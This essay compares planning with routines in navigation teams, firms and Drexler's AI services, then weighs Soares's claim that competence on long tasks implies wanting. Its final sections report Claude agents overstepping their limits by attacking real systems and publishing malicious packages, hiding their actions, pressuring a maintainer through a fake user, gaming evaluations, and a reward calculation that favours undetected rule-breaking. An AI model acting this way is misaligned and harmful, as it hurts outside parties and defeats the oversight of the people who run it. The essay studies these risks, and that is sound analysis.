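People also reuse plans. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies*, found that volunteers divided such tasks into subtasks and came to favor particular sequences of moves for them, which differed from person to person. Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, compare this to planning a trip to the cinema in London. Someone who works near Tottenham Court Road can start from the familiar route there, while someone more often at Victoria station might take the Circle Line, so neither has to work out the whole trip again.

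### Deciding along the way

Many actions don't need even a short plan. Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, accept that people often make and follow plans, but argue that people also continually decide what to do now. Their program, Pengi, plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks (Spector, *Situated Activity*). The penguin and the bees can kick the blocks to make them slide.

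Pengi has no explicit world model. Its rules refer to things by their role, such as the bee that is chasing the penguin, so the same rule works for any bee. Agre and Chapman call the result "apparently planful activity". Blockhead, Chapman's block-stacking program, works similarly.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument about people, using the example of a canoeist who studies a set of rapids from above and plans a way down. Once in the water, the canoeist has to respond to the current and may abandon the details of the plan. The plan is still useful because it helps the canoeist start in a good position.

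*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two kinds of navigator. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets out for an island and responds to conditions on the way, which Gladwin thought involved no planning beyond the intention to get there.

The contrast may be too sharp. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes Micronesian navigators who track their progress by picturing real or imaginary islands beyond the horizon against the movement of the stars. They have a model of where they are, even without a written course. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) also rejects the general claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity.

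### How a navigation team finds its position

Hutchins's main example is a United States Navy ship entering San Diego harbor. At sea, one person can usually navigate alone. Near land, the work can be too much for one person, so a team of up to ten takes over and determines the ship's position about every three minutes. Charles Bazerman summarizes the procedure in *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book.

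| Step | Person | Tools | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two observers, one on each side of the ship | Telescopic sights, gyrocompass | Find three landmarks and read the direction of each as a number |
| 2 | Recorder | Intercom, log | Write down the numbers and repeat them aloud |
| 3 | Plotter | Chart, protractor-like tool | Draw a line on the chart for each direction |
| 4 | Depth operator | Depth sounder | Measure the water depth at the same moment |
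| 5 | Navigator and assistant | Chart, log, radar and other readings | Check the results and give orders for steering |

The observers can do their job without knowing where the ship is. The plotter can find the position without seeing the shore, because surveyors have already charted the landmarks. The senior members understand the whole procedure, but Bazerman notes that at any moment no one is aware of everything that is happening.

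The procedure also exposes mistakes. Two lines on a chart cross at a single point even if one is wrong. The third line normally makes a small triangle with the other two, and a bad reading makes the triangle larger. For example, a 10-degree error in reading the direction of a landmark 2 kilometers away shifts the line by about 350 meters at the ship's position.

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found that teams on the ships they studied made surprisingly many mistakes but caught and corrected nearly all of them. Observers often failed to notice implausible readings because they treated them as mere numbers. The plotter had to use the readings as directions and was better placed to see that something was wrong. Sailors also start with the simple jobs and move on to those that use the results, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Seifert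 and Hutchins think nobody arranged careers this way to catch mistakes.

Hutchins treats the whole team as a computing system with abilities that its members lack. Button (1997), in a review of *Cognition in the Wild*, objects that this vocabulary adds nothing, because Hutchins's description of who does what is just as convincing without it. The point about planning depends only on how the team divides the work, so the objection doesn't affect it.

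Some of the work still requires looking ahead. Seifert and Hutchins describe a ship that was west of its harbor at noon and had to be back by four o'clock. Someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go. The novice marked off four hours of travel from the harbor, forgetting that the ship also needed time to get back. If the harbor was an hour away, the ship had three hours to spare and could go west for an hour and a half before turning around. The chart makes this easier to work out, but someone has to consider the return trip before the ship turns.

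### Routines and small corrections

Organizations can keep such divided work going for years. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argue that firms do much of their work through routines, which are regular ways of producing, hiring, pricing and so on. Employees need to know only their own jobs and how to respond to the messages they receive. A firm preserves its knowledge largely by continuing to use it. In Nelson and Winter's models, firms look for new methods mainly when the old ones are no longer profitable enough.

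Suppose a shop sells 10 boxes of a product a day and deliveries take three days. A clerk follows the rule "when 40 boxes are left, order 100". The shop can follow this rule for decades without running out, and the clerk never has to predict sales. But whoever chose 40 had to know that the shop would sell about 30 boxes before the delivery arrived and should keep 10 spare. If sales double, the shop will run out before each delivery unless someone changes the rule.

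In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how administrators manage without a complete plan. They compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, try one of them, and expect to make further changes. They don't need to agree on the final goal. In Lindblom's example, liberals supported expanding old-age insurance in the United States to strengthen federal welfare programs, while conservatives supported it to reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

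Frequent corrections can replace a lot of foresight. A ship that steers 2 degrees off course for 100 kilometers ends up about 3.5 kilometers off its intended track. If the crew checks the ship's position and corrects its course every 930 meters, or about every three minutes at 10 knots, it never drifts more than about 32 meters.

This works only if the crew can find the error while there is still time to correct it, before the ship hits a rock. Lindblom acknowledged that small steps can also miss a much better policy that is very different from the present one. Some projects can't be tested in small steps at all. Unlike a tax, which a government can adjust every year, a bridge has to be finished before anyone can see whether it helps traffic.

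### Drexler's AI services

K. Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that very capable AI could be a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, rather than a single agent pursuing long-term goals. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost any task. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services.

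People could develop a new medicine by dividing the work among separate services. One service proposes molecules, another predicts their side effects, and a third designs laboratory tests. People decide which candidates to test in patients. The project might take ten years, but each service could finish its part in a day and keep no goal afterward.

The proposal allows long-range planning, but it separates how far ahead a system plans from how long it keeps pursuing a result. For example, one service could compare ten-year plans for the project, give the best ones to the people in charge and stop. It might search deeply, but it wouldn't carry out the plan itself.

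If developers reward the molecule service only for good molecules, influencing the later tests doesn't increase its reward. MONA also prevents later results from rewarding earlier steps. If developers instead train all the services together on whether the medicine sells, they could reward the molecule service for anything that helps sales, including making the tests easier to pass. Training a single language model on outcomes already links early and late steps in this way. Drexler was writing before companies had models that could complete tasks that take people a day or more. These models show that a single system can do much of what he expected from many.

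### Where the planning went

One reply to these examples is that someone planned earlier. Surveyors made the chart, engineers designed the gyrocompass, and naval regulations set out many of the team's duties. Gladwin also observed, in a passage quoted in the chapter *Plans* (2012), that once a European navigator has a plan, carrying it out takes only "a minimum of thought". On this view, routines store the results of earlier planning, as Schoppers's caches do. However, people developed many of these tools and practices over centuries by keeping what worked, so the earlier work included a lot of trial and error as well as planning.

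Routines can also fail when conditions change. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a large ship that lost its gyrocompass, an important navigation instrument, while entering a harbor. To get the direction to each landmark, the team had to add the ship's compass heading, two corrections and the landmark's angle from the bow. The old division of labor did not include this arithmetic. After what Hutchins calls a "rather chaotic search", the team settled into a new arrangement that worked well.

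The team made some of the changes deliberately, but the new division of labor mostly came about as people adjusted to what their own tasks seemed to require. Hutchins concludes that the team had found the solution before any of its members understood it. The team searched by trying arrangements on a moving ship, which was closer to training than to planning. This was risky, because a serious mistake could have put the ship aground before they found an arrangement that worked.

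Another reply is that a system whose parts each do short jobs can still produce long-term results. Suppose a chain of shops promotes the managers who gain the most customers each month, and other managers copy their methods. No manager plans beyond the next month, yet over ten years the chain may drive every rival out of business, whether or not it can be said to want this. Similarly, in Drexler's proposal, limiting each service may not limit what the whole collection eventually does.

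The way people carry out long projects therefore weakens the argument that long tasks require deep internal search. People can reach distant goals with shallow plans if someone has already found good routines or if there is time to correct mistakes. When neither is true, someone has to search, in their head, on paper or by experiment. A language model could likewise rely on training, written notes and tools that people designed, so its success on a long project wouldn't show that it had planned the project internally.

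## Does achieving distant outcomes require reasoning from consequences?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that because the world is large and full of surprises, an AI system that reaches distant targets must keep finding ways around obstacles and then head for the same target again. If every obstacle sent it toward a new target, it would rarely reach the original one.

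Soares calls this behavior wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system. In his example, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

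In 2023, language models were poor at long projects and didn't seem to want very much. Soares considers these more or less the same fact. He wrote that it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, if AI became good at long tasks without wanting more. Wanting and the ability to do long tasks are both matters of degree, and a chess program already has some of each, since it steers the game toward checkmate whatever its opponent does.

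### Why a plan can't be finished in advance

Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a full plan for such a task beforehand. Suppose a biologist will do 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and choose each experiment in light of the earlier results. A complete plan has to cover about 1.7 billion situations, but the biologist will face only 20 of them. The planner would also have to work out what every possible result would mean, including results that would overturn the theory behind the experiments. Doing the experiments and thinking about only the results that occur takes far less work, and in this sense Soares calls a reasoner a compressed plan.

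He concludes that asking an AI for a plan, instead of letting it act, doesn't avoid the problem. For a hard enough task, the AI will find no plan, give one that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, or ask for new observations at every step and return a single action that people may be unable to evaluate. In the last two cases, safety depends on the reasoner.

Like Ginsberg's objection to universal plans, the calculation shows only that something has to respond to events as they happen, and a reactive policy such as Blockhead does that too. Soares's point about overturned theories is harder to answer. If a result fits no known explanation, the biologist may have no habit that covers it and so have to work out what to do next. Some long tasks produce many results like that, but others, such as setting up office computers, produce very few.

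### Three claims about a capable agent

Three claims are easy to run together here:

- **Goal-directed behavior:** the system keeps steering toward an outcome despite obstacles.
- **Internal search:** it forms possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and chooses on that basis.
- **A fixed goal of its own:** it keeps pursuing the same outcome whatever its users ask for.

Simple machines show that none of these guarantees the others.

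| System | Goal-directed behavior | Internal search | Fixed goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot that follows whatever course the crew enters | Yes | No | No |
| The same autopilot with one course built in | Yes | No | Yes |
| Program that prints the shortest route to any address | No | Yes | No |
| Chess program that searches and always plays to win | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The autopilot is a feedback controller, a device that measures an error and acts to reduce it. Suppose it has to keep a ship on a straight line across an ocean. Every minute it measures how many meters the ship is off the line, x, and adds this to a running total, s. It then steers the ship back by half of x plus a tenth of s. If a current pushes the ship sideways by d meters a minute, the distance from the line a minute later is

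x − 0.5x − 0.1s + d

When a current of 20 meters a minute starts, the ship drifts about 29 meters off the line by the third minute. Meanwhile, the running total grows until the correction it produces cancels the current. After 15 minutes, the ship is less than a meter from the line. The autopilot never measures the current, and it can correct for a different one in the same way. It does the same small calculation each minute, whether the voyage lasts an hour or a week.

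Within a narrow range, this is wanting in the behaviorist sense, but the autopilot never compares possible rudder movements or predicts where they would lead. So goal-directed behavior doesn't imply internal search, however distant the outcome. As with stored reactions, the reasoning came earlier, when the engineers had to think about consequences to choose the numbers. If they had used 2.5 instead of 0.5, every correction would have sent the ship even farther off the line on the other side.

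Soares could answer that an iceberg would defeat this autopilot. His definition requires a system to overcome a wide variety of obstacles, and the autopilot handles only one kind. That reply is fair, but it makes variety the important factor instead of length. Even varied obstacles don't always require search, because trial and error is often enough when mistakes can be undone.

One participant in the discussion of Soares's post argued that nobody concludes autopilots are becoming more like agents with desires because they fly planes for longer and in more varied conditions. The participant thought that what language models had achieved by 2023 mostly showed that those tasks were easier than they had seemed.

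### Can a system plan for a goal without wanting it?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, disagreed with Soares in the same discussion. A language model asked how to achieve X can suggest good steps and revise them when obstacles appear, and it can do the same if asked about Y instead. To Christiano, this shows that the model is good at predicting which actions lead to which results, but not that it wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk, because the person can change the goal by changing the prompt. The route program in the table is a simple example of such a system.

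He accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". On Soares's definition, any system that achieves a long-term goal almost automatically counts as wanting it. But the usual arguments about AI risk concern an AI whose goals people can't control or test, and which might undermine their safety measures. The definition alone doesn't show that a system that achieves long-term goals would be like this.

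Christiano also rejects the emphasis on task length. He expects a system that gets high reward in many different contexts to be especially likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently went along with reward in training. He thinks this tendency grows with competence in general and has little to do with long tasks.

He asked for an example of a task that an AI couldn't do before it wanted things. Soares had mentioned writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. Christiano pointed out that a writer can decide on a later event, note it down and then add hints of it to the earlier chapters. Another participant offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere, in which a model trained only on pre-1991 text would have to come up with certain later ideas about what goals to give a superintelligent machine. This would mainly test original thinking rather than the ability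 to do long tasks.

A participant who mostly agreed with Soares replied that a model that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. The participant was defending Soares's title, but also accepting that the link between long tasks and wanting doesn't by itself show that capable AI will be dangerous.

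### Asking for one step at a time

Others questioned whether anyone needs an agent that holds on to a goal for months, since people could describe the current situation to a model each morning and ask what to do next. The model would not need a goal that lasts from one day to the next, but it would still need foresight to choose well.

Training could also discourage long-term goals. In one participant's example, an AI works on a project for six months while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help the project. That would take about 1,000 ratings at 40 hours a week. The AI might then learn to want the rater's approval without wanting the final result. (MONA later used a similar form of approval.) The participant accepted that hourly ratings might work less well than rewarding results, but noted that rewarding only the outcome of six-month projects would be very expensive.

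The same participant compared such systems to companies, which can pursue long-term goals even if their employees don't. Someone objected that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who in turn want to satisfy their own bosses. The participant agreed, but argued that these wants can be short-term, and that a want's time horizon makes a large difference to how dangerous it is.

As with Drexler's AI services, a system may not share the limits of its parts. A program could repeatedly ask a model for the next step toward X and carry it out. The program and model would together form a persistent agent, although examining the model alone wouldn't reveal one. Another participant thought it might matter little in practice whether long tasks require wanting. Developers will build agents either way, because people find it useful to have systems that do things for them.

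### From wanting something to wanting the wrong thing

Soares's second claim, for which he says he gives even less argument, is that training an AI to achieve a target may produce an AI that wants something else. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants used to lead to more descendants, but people who had them later invented birth control. An AI could similarly learn to want a mix of things that accompanied success in training. If people then tried to shut it down, they would be in its way, and it would be very good at getting around obstacles.

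Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made their wider case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That year they also signed a statement with other members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* lists as separate points that superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, so the second point needs its own support. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticizes one of the book's central arguments and holds that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, an AI with strange goals of its own might not cause disaster.

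Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepts the link between long tasks and wanting. In a review of Soares's post, he describes two reactions to the same fact. People worried about AI are relieved that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, while people who want AI to run companies are disappointed and try to fix it. To the extent that they succeed, the first group has more to worry about. But Byrnes also thought that the post was unclear and said nothing about the reasons for hope, so he voted against including it in a selection of the best posts of 2023. He suggests three ways to avoid disaster, at least in principle:

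- The AI could also want to be honest and helpful, strongly enough to override its long-term goal when they conflict.
- Training could build the long-term want in such a way that turning against people never looks attractive to the AI, even in new situations. Byrnes doubts that the methods proposed for this are practical.
- People could decide not to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, and keep humans involved in its decisions, despite the economic pressure to do otherwise.

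### What agents did in 2026

Language models can do much longer tasks than in 2023, so Soares's prediction can now be tested. One of his critics argued that the goals of language-model agents were easy to control because people wrote the prompts and could read the models' reasoning. But the critic added that this might no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which companies have since used far more heavily.

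In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a practice machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time without human involvement.

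The most serious case looks a lot like Soares's description. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package in a public software repository, and needed an email address to open an account there. It tried to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service that the repository accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used one of them to get into a company's database.

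Anthropic found that the models were reckless, in that they tended to keep working on the task even when that could do harm. It also found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. When other copies of the model were shown the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

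The company's researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from points during the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Soares can cite the model's persistence, since it got past one obstacle after another for hours and continued despite signs of real harm. But the incidents don't support his second claim, that AI will end up with goals nobody asked for. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and in some cases they tried to stop it.

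That finding supports Christiano, since the goal came from the prompt. But choosing an agent's goal didn't control how far the agent would go to reach it. Part of the trouble was that none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 realized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to restrain with information. An AI with no fixed goal of its own can therefore do serious harm while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

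The incidents are weaker evidence about length. An unreleased model with roughly the same capabilities as Mythos 5 stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the systems were real. This may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking in reruns. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If recklessness simply came with the ability to do long tasks, the newer models should be more reckless, assuming they are at least as good at such tasks. However, the newer models took the harmful action only after writing, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

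More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. This gives some support to Byrnes's first suggestion, that other wants could override the drive to finish a task, but a rate of 30 percent shows that they don't do so reliably.

These incidents are evidence for goal-directed behavior, the first of the three claims, but they don't settle the second. They also don't show that the models searched internally, because much of the reasoning was in writing and many steps could have been responses to the failure of the previous one. A good troubleshooting habit, for example, would be enough for a model to persist and try another email service after its first attempt failed.

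### Rewarding high scores

Christiano is now much more worried than his replies to Soares might suggest. In November 2026, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he cited another Claude incident, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent posted malicious code to a software project, then tried to hide what it had done and used a fake user to pressure the project's maintainer. Christiano said the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle", a description that would fit in Soares's post.

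His explanation is different, though. According to Field, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton think that training gives AI an incentive to get high scores and doesn't teach it to help people, and that systems learn to game the scoring as they become more complex. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can recognize when people are testing them, and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This fits his view in 2023, when he expected AI to want reward or something closely tied to it. He sees a greater danger now, but these reports don't show that he has come to accept Soares's argument about length.

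Reward can favor breaking rules even in very short tasks. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can teach agents to treat safety rules as obstacles whenever violations earn more on average, after penalties, than obedience does. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and loses 1 if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. It succeeds 50 percent of the time if it obeys the rule and 90 percent if it doesn't, and the monitor catches one violation in five. Breaking the rule then earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for obeying it. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the incentive exists even in a single-step task, although a longer task may offer more chances to break rules unnoticed.

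The two explanations are hard to tell apart by observing current models, because companies train them on long, varied tasks and also reward the results. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the danger came mainly from long tasks, developers could reduce it by giving AI only short ones. On Christiano's account, a model trained on thousands of different short tasks could still learn to pursue reward, so developers would also have to fix what they reward. He doesn't expect that to be enough for long. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, Patel (2026) says Christiano thinks better grading and fewer exploitable rewards will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control.
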